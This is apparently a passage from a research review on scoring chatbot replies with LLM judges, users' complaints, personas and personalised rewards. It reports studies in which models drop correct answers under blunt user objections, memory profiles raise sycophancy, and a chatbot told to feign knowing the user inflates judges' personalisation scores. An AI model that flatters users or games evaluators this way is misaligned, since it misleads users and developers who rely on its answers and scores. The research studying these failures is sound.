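All of this used simulated users, and the simulator produced a hidden label with each message. Real users don't label their messages, so a developer would need a classifier to do it, but GPT-4o-mini missed most of the feedback in Liu and colleagues' conversations. FACA also needs several attempts at each request and a user's reaction to each attempt. Logs contain only one attempt, which brings back the replay problem.

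### How much context does an evaluator need?

An evaluator that scores a whole conversation has to read all of it, but one that scores a single reply may not need to. Huang and colleagues' main experiment offers some guidance, although it tested chatbots rather than evaluators. Four models answered the logged messages with the full history and with several shortened versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

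Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, worked about as well as the full history or better for three of the four models. Keeping just the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot.

The researchers also found, as Ye and colleagues had, that a chatbot's earlier replies can mislead it. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. With the old reply in its context, the model copied a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug. An LLM classifier found this kind of carry-over in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies to 150 WildChat conversations. For the three most common types, every flagged case disappeared when the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, so the cause was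 the content of the replies, not their length.

Judges might be misled in the same way, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a judge that saw only the user's messages. Replies written without access to the chatbot's earlier replies now often did about as well as those written with it. Perhaps the full history had biased the judge towards replies that resembled earlier ones. But a judge that can't see the earlier replies can't detect when a new one fails to build on them. One researcher checked 80 of GPT-5's quality verdicts and agreed with 74, but the original users didn't judge any of the replies, so the experiment doesn't show which judge was closer to their view.

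A sensible minimum context for scoring one reply is all the user's messages, the latest exchange, and any earlier reply the user refers to. All the user's messages are needed because a condition such as "no salary" may appear only in the first. To detect contradictions, the evaluator also needs the chatbot's earlier replies in full. A developer can test a shorter context by having the evaluator score the same replies with and without the full history, then asking people to judge the cases where the scores differ.

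## Do users' corrections tell us something that judges miss?

Researchers disagree about whether users' corrections are useful at all. The disagreement stems from a choice developers make when a conversation log contains the user's reaction to a reply, which is whether to show that reaction to a judge. In 2025, Liu and colleagues described user feedback as a noisy training signal, partly because replies rewritten to address a complaint often scored no better than replies written without it. According to a 2026 study, complaints do improve replies, but LLM judges overlook the improvement.

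### Rewriting replies with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which a user seemed dissatisfied with a reply. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the original chatbots, wrote two new replies to each request. It was given the original reply and the complaint for one, and only the request for the other. A reward model then compared replies twice, once with the complaint in its input and once without it.

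| Share of comparisons won | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, hidden | WildChat, shown | WildChat, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reply using the complaint, against new reply from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| New reply using the complaint, against the original reply | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| New reply from scratch, against the original reply | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Original chatbot's next reply, against its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

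When the reward model also sees the user's complaint, the replies GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading that complaint do about as well as the ones it wrote without it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and lose slightly more often than they win on WildChat. Reading the complaint therefore seems to have hurt the replies much less than the 19% alone would suggest. Still, replies written to satisfy a complaint should win clearly when the reward model can see that complaint, and they don't on either dataset.

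Some of the messages counted as complaints may have been something else, because the researchers picked them out with their automatic detector, which often raised false alarms. A rewrite based on an ordinary follow-up question would have drifted from the original request for no good reason.

With the user's complaint hidden, the reward model scored the chatbot's first reply higher than its corrected reply in roughly three-quarters of cases (last row of the table). This matters to anyone who builds preference pairs by treating the corrected reply as better. Some of the model's rankings are reasonable, because a correction may be a poor answer to the original request if, for instance, it contains only the changed line of a program.

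### Training on the rewritten replies

Liu and colleagues then trained two small chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's new replies, using 20,000 conversations each time. GPT-4 scored the trained chatbots on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench. Each score below is an average over five training runs. The arrows show how the score changed when the chatbot was trained on replies written with the user's complaint instead of replies written without it.

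| Chatbot and source of conversations | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and left it unchanged in the fourth, but it lowered the WildBench score in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score ended below its 26.0 from before any of this training.

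WildBench's questions average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and users have usually spelled out what they want. The researchers suggest that a chatbot trained to meet wishes the user hadn't yet expressed may follow explicit instructions less closely. This is plausible, since a chatbot trained on many shortened letters might shorten one for a user who asked for two full pages. The choice of judging prompt probably didn't cause the decline, because it also appeared with WildBench's own prompt in the one set of chatbots the researchers checked.

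Choosing conversations that contained complaints didn't help much by itself. When GPT-4o-mini wrote all the replies from scratch, training on these conversations instead of random ones raised Vicuna's MT-Bench scores, lowered Mistral's, and did not improve any WildBench score.

Kleine Buening and colleagues had more success with a different method, which adjusts individual words according to how the user's next message changes their probability. All four of their chatbots improved on IFEval, though only by 0.2 to 1.3 points. A program marks that benchmark, so an LLM judge can't have distorted these results.

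The choice of conversations also mattered. Qwen3-8B gained 1.1 points on IFEval from conversations selected for feedback and 0.6 points from the same number of random WildChat conversations. On difficult prompts, the selected conversations raised its score from 14.0 to 15.5, while the random ones lowered it to 13.4. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged replies cut its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.9% to 18.9%. The chatbots therefore learned from the users' messages, since the old replies alone did harm.

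### Planted errors and real complaints

The reply to Liu and colleagues came from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. To be sure what was wrong with a reply, they planted the errors themselves. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error:

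- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It left out a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every account.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a wrong one.
- It reversed a logical condition, so that a program installed only for people who weren't administrators.

Gemini also wrote a short complaint that a user might send about each error. People checked 64 of the faulty answers and agreed that 92% were wrong.

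Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised every faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 cases of real feedback from the ShareLM collection. They had first used Gemini to remove feedback that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, which was just over half of it.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did two separate jobs. As a checker, it read the complaint and decided whether each revision fixed the problem. As a judge, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the checker found that the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other didn't.

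| Errors and reviser | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

Another of the paper's tables gives slightly different rates for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 49.2% and 80.8%, but the complaint helped a great deal in both tables.

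Even a vague complaint helped. On a sample of the planted errors, telling the model only that its answer was wrong raised the share fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, roughly a third of the gain from a complaint that explained the fix. In those cases the model could correct the answer without being told how, so not all of the benefit came from information it lacked.

### Did the judge really miss the fix?

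Across all the real cases revised by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the revision made without the complaint 55.4% of the time and the one made with it 32.5% of the time. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions often fixed the problem. The 34.0% in the table is more troubling because Gemini 3.1 Pro had agreed, when it could read the complaint, that only one revision fixed the problem, and it then usually chose the other.

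This result depends on the checker, which was unreliable on real conversations. Its agreement with a human annotator had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. If the checker and annotator each said yes about 60% of the time, close to the average in the table, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed in about 64% of cases. The 0.24 comes from only 63 examples, so the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5.

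The judge chose the revision made with the complaint in 34% of the 215 cases and, if the overall figures cover all 1,000 real cases, in about 32% of the other 785. So fixing the problem, as the checker saw it, made almost no difference to the verdict. The judge may have missed the fixes, or the checker's decisions may have been close to random, which would make the 215 cases much like any others. For Qwen's revisions, the corresponding figures are 54% and 28%, so the checker and the judge were responding to at least some of the same faults.

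A revision can also fix the user's problem but be worse overall. It might correct a date but drop a useful paragraph, in which case a judge could fairly prefer the original. The annotators said they couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions, and the researchers found it too difficult to have people compare the long replies. As a result, nobody knows how often a careful person would have agreed with the judge.

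Planted errors provide firmer evidence because the error was known and the checker agreed well with people. With these errors, the judge did poorly for a strong 2026 model. It chose Gemini's fixed answer in 54.6% of cases and the answer that was still wrong in 39.0%, and called the rest ties.

The judge could usually recognise the errors when they were the only difference between two answers. It chose o3's original answer over the faulty copy in 96.6% to 99.4% of pairs, depending on the type of error. Even if all its failures in that test had been among the 205 difficult cases, it would still have been right on more than three-quarters of them. The errors were much harder to detect between two revisions that differed in many ways.

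Style probably accounts for some of those other differences. According to an LLM classifier, revisions made with a complaint contained more substantive changes, while those made without one more often improved tone, length or formatting. The researchers also had Gemini take the answers it had revised without the complaint and revise them again, once with the complaint and once without it. The judge preferred the second revision made without the complaint, by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the second revision with the complaint fixed the error, the judge chose it 34.2% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by having the model change only the part of the reply that the complaint concerns, so that the two versions are otherwise identical.

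Older evidence suggests that users' complaints are more than noise. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a paper on Meta's chatbot, three crowdworkers rated each of a sample of the chatbot's messages that users had liked or disliked. Of the messages that users had disliked, 79% were also disliked by at least one worker, compared with 30% of those that users had liked. The users may have been wrong about the 21% that no worker disliked, or may have known something that the workers didn't.

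### Models judge worse where they can't improve a reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a judge overlooks the same errors that it would fail to fix. They could not test this on Gemini 3 Flash's own revisions, because where Gemini had fixed the error both with and without the complaint, neither revision was clearly better. Instead, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one made with the complaint had fixed the planted error.

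Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. This would explain why the judge was much more accurate on Qwen's revisions than on Gemini's. Many errors that were too hard for Qwen were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas an error that was too hard for Gemini 3 Flash was likely to be difficult for Gemini 3.1 Pro too. Qwen judged its own revisions with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a small trial with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2% of the time.

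The 15.5-point drop might occur simply because some errors are subtle and harder for every model to fix and to notice. To show that a judge has its own blind spots, the researchers would need a second judge with different strengths, whose accuracy dropped on different cases.

Either explanation is a problem for developers who use a model to judge others of similar ability. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a method in which the judge answers the question first and uses its own answer as a guide. The method works best where the judge usually answers correctly, and a judge that is confident in a wrong answer marks down correct ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A user's correction can supply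 information from outside the models, if someone can verify the correction.

No one has yet run the experiment that would settle most of the dispute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not show the complaint to the judge that compared the two revisions. Liu and colleagues did show it to their reward model, and the replies written with the complaint still didn't score higher. But they used an older evaluator and hadn't removed complaints that reflected personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised replies without training a chatbot on them, so their results can't explain the lower WildBench scores.

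### Should the judge see the complaint?

In general, a judge can't detect a conflict with information it doesn't have. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of more than ten, on claims that were supposed to follow from a source text. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. With it, their accuracy rose to between 77.5% and 79.5%, and the weakest judge with the source easily beat the strongest without it.

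But extra information can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference answer helped with questions that had one right answer. For news summaries, which can be good in many different ways, adding a reference summary removed most of the benefit of giving the judge the source. Users' complaints probably vary in the same way. "The meeting is on Tuesday" gives a judge a fact to check, but "I'd have started with the budget" describes only one of many acceptable letters.

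A user who complains is also asserting that the answer was wrong, and models may defer to that judgment. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then gave each model an opposing argument, either as a user's objection or to compare side by side with its own answer. The table shows how often three of the models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

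| Model | User objects | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |

GPT-4o mini was the only one of the eight models that gave way more often in the side-by-side comparison. The models gave way most often to blunt objections. When the user said what the answer should be without giving reasons, they abandoned a correct answer 75.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% when the user gave a full argument. Complaints in chat logs tend to be short and blunt.

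These models were being challenged on their own answers, and a judge reading someone else's conversation may be less easily swayed. But *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing scores from an earlier evaluation compromises a judge's independence, and a complaint is much like a low score. A developer can lower the risk by turning the complaint into a neutral question, such as asking the judge whether the letter mentions salary without telling it that an annoyed user said it did.

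A judge may not use a user's correction even when it is shown one. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges tended to rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference answer. This protects a correct reply when the user is mistaken, but it also means that a judge may reject a valid correction when its own knowledge is wrong.

### When hindsight is unfair to the first reply

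Neither a training label nor a judge should penalize a reply for missing something the user asked for only later. What the judge is shown should therefore depend on whether the user's follow-up message adds a new request.

| User's next message | Could the first reply have met it? | What to show the judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I said no salary" | Yes, the request included it | The condition, as something to check |
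| "That law changed last year" | Yes, if the claim is true and was public | The claim, with evidence for or against it |
| "Make it warmer" | No, the user hadn't asked | Nothing when scoring the first reply |
| "That's wrong" | Unclear | A neutral request to check the reply for errors |

It is fair to judge the second letter by "Make it warmer" because the chatbot had received that request before writing the letter. But it is unfair to compare two chatbots by a complaint that only one of them received before writing. The experiments with revised replies deliberately created this unequal access to test whether the complaint helped.

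If a message such as a user's complaint shouldn't count, the developer should remove it from the judge's input, because telling the judge to ignore it may not undo its effect. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and language models may do the same. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from withholding it.

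Whether a judge should see a user's fair complaint depends on what the score is for. A judge that makes training labels should see it, because the aim is to get the label right. An evaluator being tested should not, because it won't have the complaint in use. Comparing the same judge's verdicts with and without the complaint is also informative. If the judge picks the 300-word letter but switches after seeing "Too long, and I said no salary", it missed something it could have checked, because both conditions were in the original request. If it switches only after seeing "make it warmer", its first verdict may have been sound.

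## Whose satisfaction does a score measure?

A user may ask for a warmer cover letter because the letter was cold, because most applicants prefer a warmer style, or because this particular user does. An evaluator's score can measure three corresponding things. General quality is what makes a reply good for anyone who sends the same request, such as correct facts and the right length. Average preference is what most people would choose. Personal satisfaction is how pleased the person who asked would be. A correct, formal letter could please most applicants and still disappoint one who wants to sound relaxed.

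### Feedback that applies to one person

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted complaints from real conversations and used Gemini 3 Flash to label whether addressing each one would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. The label was yes for 47.9% of the complaints. A human annotator checked 165 of the labels, found 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

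In another case, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This preference is useful for answering that user, but a reward model that treated it as a general complaint would learn to give pasta recipes with cheese low scores even when the user hasn't asked for vegan food.

The 47.9% depends on how the instructions distinguish problems relevant to everyone from personal wishes. Factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information count as relevant to everyone, while "Make it shorter" is given as an example of a personal wish. But some replies are too long for almost anybody, so the figure probably leaves out complaints that most users would share.

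### What an average hides

Jin and colleagues estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from summaries that a language model wrote of their messages.

| | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert-level, 59.8% | Easy for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Length | Expansive, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Formal, 84.5% | Casual, 4.9% | 10.6% |
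| Structure | Structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

A reward model that always favoured the more formal reply would suit about 95% of the users with a clear preference on tone, while one that always favoured the longer reply would suit only 58% of those with a clear preference on length. Knowing the user should therefore help much more with length than with tone. But some of these preferences may come from the task rather than the user. A student who uses a chatbot only for essays will seem to like formal writing, but may want something else for a birthday message.

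Preferences also differ between groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots on subjects they chose themselves. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people may have asked about different things, so this doesn't prove that they would judge the same reply differently.

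Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data. Arena's operators can't easily do the same, because its voters are anonymous and choose to take part. Without weights, the largest group dominates. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a subset of Petrova and colleagues' votes in which one ethnic group cast about 62%. The paper also finds that groups of Arena voters often disagree about which of two chatbots is better.

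General evaluators capture part of what individuals want. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote pairs of replies in which only one met criteria specific to the person who had asked. Without any information about that person, the best evaluator, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the matching reply in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. It may have succeeded partly because the matching replies were also better in general. The researchers meant the two replies to differ only in personal fit, but their annotators rated the matching replies about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

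### A judge with a memory of past ratings

PersTurnBench is the most direct attempt to predict what one person will think of a reply. Wang and colleagues tested their evaluator on the 6,474 ratings that the benchmark's 90 users gave after assigned planning conversations in Chinese. The users, many of them students, earned about 8 to 10 yuan per conversation.

The evaluator needs no training. To predict a person's ratings of gift advice, for example, it works as follows:

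1. It collects the same person's rated conversations about recipes, travel and skills. It sees none of their ratings of gift advice.
2. The language model Qwen3-8B turns these into a memory. The memory records the person's average rating and how often they gave each score, what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5, and any unusual requirements or preferred format.
3. Qwen3-8B reads the memory, a short profile, the recent conversation and the new reply, and gives the reply a score from 1 to 5.
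4. A calibration step adjusts the scores to match how the person usually rates.

The main version of the calibration keeps the order of the scores and replaces their values. For n replies, ranked from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best,

calibrated score = F⁻¹((rank + 0.5) / n),

where F⁻¹ finds the rating at that percentile of the person's past ratings. Suppose 20% of someone's past ratings were 3s, 40% were 4s and 40% were 5s. Five new replies fall at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, so they get 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. This corrects a judge that is too generous for a strict user. It also means that one of the five must get a 3, even if all five were excellent.

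The table compares methods by their correlation with users' own ratings and by their F1 score for detecting unsatisfactory replies, those rated 3 or lower. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Correlation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no examples or personal data (zero-shot) | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Judge with a detailed general rubric | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Judge shown the user's similar past turns and ratings | 0.14 | 0.02 |
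| User's rating of the most similar past turn, copied | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with memory and calibration | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The memory nearly doubles the zero-shot judge's correlation. But copying one old rating, without judging the new reply, achieves most of that improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing how a person uses the scale.

Suppose Ana rates three replies 5, 5 and 4, while Ben rates three others 3, 4 and 3. A program that predicts each person's average for every reply they rated has a correlation of 0.82 with the actual ratings, even though it can't distinguish between replies rated by the same person. Subtracting each person's average before calculating the correlation would remove the advantage of predicting these averages. Wang and colleagues define measures of this kind but don't include them in their main results.

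The F1 scores are better evidence that the memory helps with judging. In the full collection, about 16% of replies got a 3 or lower, so calling every reply unsatisfactory would give an F1 of about 0.27. Copying old ratings scores lower than this, while the memory-based judge scores clearly higher. Even so, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. On a subset of 20 users, a stronger model raised the correlation somewhat, from 0.34 with Qwen3-8B to 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini.

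Knowing the individual annotator had a similarly small effect in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026). Language models saw examples of one annotator's past judgments and predicted that annotator's other labels. They were right 52.7% of the time on helpfulness, compared with 46.4% for always guessing the annotator's most common label. On harmlessness they did slightly worse than that baseline (49.0% compared with 50.2%). With eight examples, accuracy on both was about four percentage points higher when the examples came from the same annotator than when they came from other people.

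### Ranking chatbots by predicted satisfaction

Wang and colleagues then used their evaluator to compare seven chatbots on 300 recorded turns from the same 90 people. Kimi K2.6 had the highest predicted satisfaction, at 4.81, and GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost as high. GPT-5.5 scored 4.69, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.64, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest score, at 4.43. The predicted share of unsatisfactory replies ranged from 1.3% for Kimi to 13.7% for MiniMax.

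None of the 90 people saw these replies. The published margins of error account for which users and turns were sampled, but not for the evaluator's mistakes, which are large compared with the gaps between most of the chatbots. Averaging would partly cancel errors that are random for each reply, but not a consistent bias toward one chatbot's style. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way to screen chatbots before a study with real users, which is a reasonable use.

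When three other chatbots received excerpts from a user's earlier conversations, predicted satisfaction with their replies fell slightly for all three. The evaluator's own memory can also lead it to misjudge replies. It criticised one reply about an anniversary gift for ignoring the user's wishes about travel and language learning, which came from other tasks.

### Personas drawn from logs

WildChat has no ratings, so Jin and colleagues infer users' preferences from their messages. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), a language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that user likes the assistant to respond. They call this list a persona. One point might be that the user wants numbers and concrete evidence.

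RLHI can use a persona in two ways. In user-guided rewrites, the chatbot revises a reply to suit the user's follow-up message, and the revision becomes the better reply in a preference pair. User-based rewards work even when the user gave no feedback. The chatbot writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores each one with the persona in its input. The usual score r(reply | context) becomes

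r(reply | context, persona),

and the replies with the highest and lowest scores form the pair. Both methods train the chatbot with DPO and put the persona in its prompt, so that it learns to answer different people differently.

The rewrites follow the users' feedback less closely than they seem to. To avoid training on the output of OpenAI's models, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's logged replies with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chatbot they were training. The users' complaints were about the old replies, so this brings back the replay problem. They also used the reward model to decide which corrections to keep, discarding any rewrite that scored below the reply it replaced, and removed other pairs that looked poor. The rewrites improved results on the researchers' user-based test by 23.4 points with this filtering and by 2.5 points without it.

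### What the personas added

The user-based test, WildChat UserEval, uses 100 people with at least ten conversations each. OpenAI's o3 writes a persona from a user's earlier conversations. Then, for each turn in the user's last five conversations, o3 chooses between the tested chatbot's reply and ChatGPT's original reply. The table shows how often o3 chose the tested chatbot.

| Training | Fits the persona | Follows instructions | Overall |
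|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewards without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| Rewrites made without feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| User-guided rewrites, persona also given in the test | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

Most of the overall improvement came from training with rewards that didn't use personas, which raised Llama's result by 15.4 points. Adding personas raised it by another 3.4 points and improved fit by 8.3. Feedback also made the rewrites more useful, by 5.7 points overall. Giving the trained chatbot a persona during the test made its replies fit better but follow instructions slightly less well. The original Llama did a little worse overall when given one.

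Personalised training did not visibly hurt performance on tests that involve no particular user. On AlpacaEval 2, user-based rewards raised Llama's score from 20.9% to 77.9%, and rewards without personas raised it to 77.0%. In a separate experiment without personas, simulated users pointed out faulty steps in mathematical solutions, and training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues also found, as WildReward did, that the same amount of data works better when it comes from more users.

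Ten people also compared the chatbots' replies. They preferred the two RLHI chatbots to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases, though they were standing in for the WildChat users. The study supports the claim that training improved the replies, but it can't show how much the personas contributed because it didn't include a chatbot trained without them.

### Checking a persona without the user

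WildChat's users are anonymous, so nobody can ask them whether their personas are right, but a reader can check whether the messages support each claim. Models often make claims that the evidence doesn't support. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked them to write, for example, a dating profile or a description of the person's home. The share of claims about the person without adequate support ranged from 35% to 49% depending on the model. These tasks encourage invention, and the average rate rose from 27% for concrete tasks to 59% for the most imaginative. RLHI's personas cover only how someone likes to be answered and usually draw on more messages, so they may be more accurate, but Jin and colleagues don't report an error rate.

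Another check compares an LLM judge with people who read the same persona. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of such readers on 90% of 419 comparisons. This shows the judge applies a profile much as other people would, but if the profile is wrong, both will make the same mistake. Judging replies on someone else's behalf is also hard. Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had to take the viewpoint of a persona unlike themselves, and several admitted to skimming the longest replies.

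Judges can also give high scores to a chatbot that only pretends to know the user. *APM* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. Its personalisation score rose by 369% when the judge had no user profile, and by 12.5% or 120% when the judge had one, depending on the kind of profile. RLHI's judge has a persona, which should offer some protection. But o3 writes that persona with the same prompt that RLHI uses in training, so a chatbot could score well by matching the kind of persona the prompt produces.

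*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that several open models, used as judges, rewarded a reply just for mentioning the user's interests, while such mentions had little effect on the judgments of human annotators or GPT-5.4. Judges can also miss replies that make too little use of what the chatbot knows about the user. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), human annotators recognised 94.4% of these replies, and the strongest evaluator reported recognised 63.9%.

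A developer could use the logs for a stricter test by hiding a user's later complaints and checking whether that user's persona predicts them better than another user's persona does. If both predict them equally well, the personas describe what most people want. Jin and colleagues compared training with and without personas, but they didn't swap personas between users.

Researchers can ask users directly when they are available. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a companion chatbot for a month, then compared the values a model inferred with the participants' own questionnaire answers. The two agreed moderately, but the model tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Thirteen participants still ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so a user's approval of a persona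 doesn't prove that it is accurate.

### Should rewards be personal?

The main argument for personal rewards is that a single reward gives everyone the majority's choice. If 58% of users want full answers and 42% want short ones, a chatbot trained on the average will write full answers for all of them. A personal reward could satisfy both groups, and it matters most to people whose tastes are uncommon. It also keeps the chatbot from giving everyone vegan recipes because one user wanted them.

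However, a chatbot that has information about a user's views may simply agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, though not in every model tested.

Personas also create a privacy risk, because a short summary is easier to misuse than a long log. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 28% of the ChatGPT memories it examined contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information. Most of the memories (84%) were grounded in what users had written, so accuracy doesn't remove the risk. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed users each inference along with the messages behind it. Doing the same with personas would at least let people object, and it would let researchers check the inferences with the users themselves, which they can't do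 with anonymous logs.

The most serious objection is the loss of a common standard. If satisfaction is the only target, a chatbot scores higher by agreeing with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Personal scores are also hard to compare, since a strict user's 4 may reflect more satisfaction than a generous user's 5. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing every chatbot on the same users and turns, but a company whose products have different users can't do that.

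The objections are weaker if personal preferences affect only qualities that can reasonably vary between users, such as length, tone and format. Facts and safety should not depend on the user. A developer could use a general evaluator to reject false or harmful replies, then use the persona to choose among the rest. This wouldn't solve the privacy problem, and it would work only as well as the general evaluator.

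### Who is missing from the logs

A personal reward can represent only people who leave enough evidence of what they like. Jin and colleagues kept only English prompts, although roughly half of WildChat's conversations are in other languages. They also required at least three conversations and meaningful feedback from each user, and dropped anyone with more than 100 conversations as a probable bot. These filters are sensible, but they exclude people who tried the chatbot once, people who never complain, and some of the heaviest human users. Their main training set came from 1,268 users.

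WildChat doesn't record age, education or occupation, so researchers can't weight its users to resemble the public the way Petrova and colleagues weighted theirs. It doesn't reliably identify individuals either. Several people can share an IP address, so one persona may describe a family or an office.

Other sources have different gaps. PersTurnBench covers Chinese speakers who had already used chatbots, and Petrova and colleagues' study covers adults in two rich countries who take part in paid online research. People who gave up on chatbots after a bad first reply, or who never tried one, hardly appear in any of these collections.
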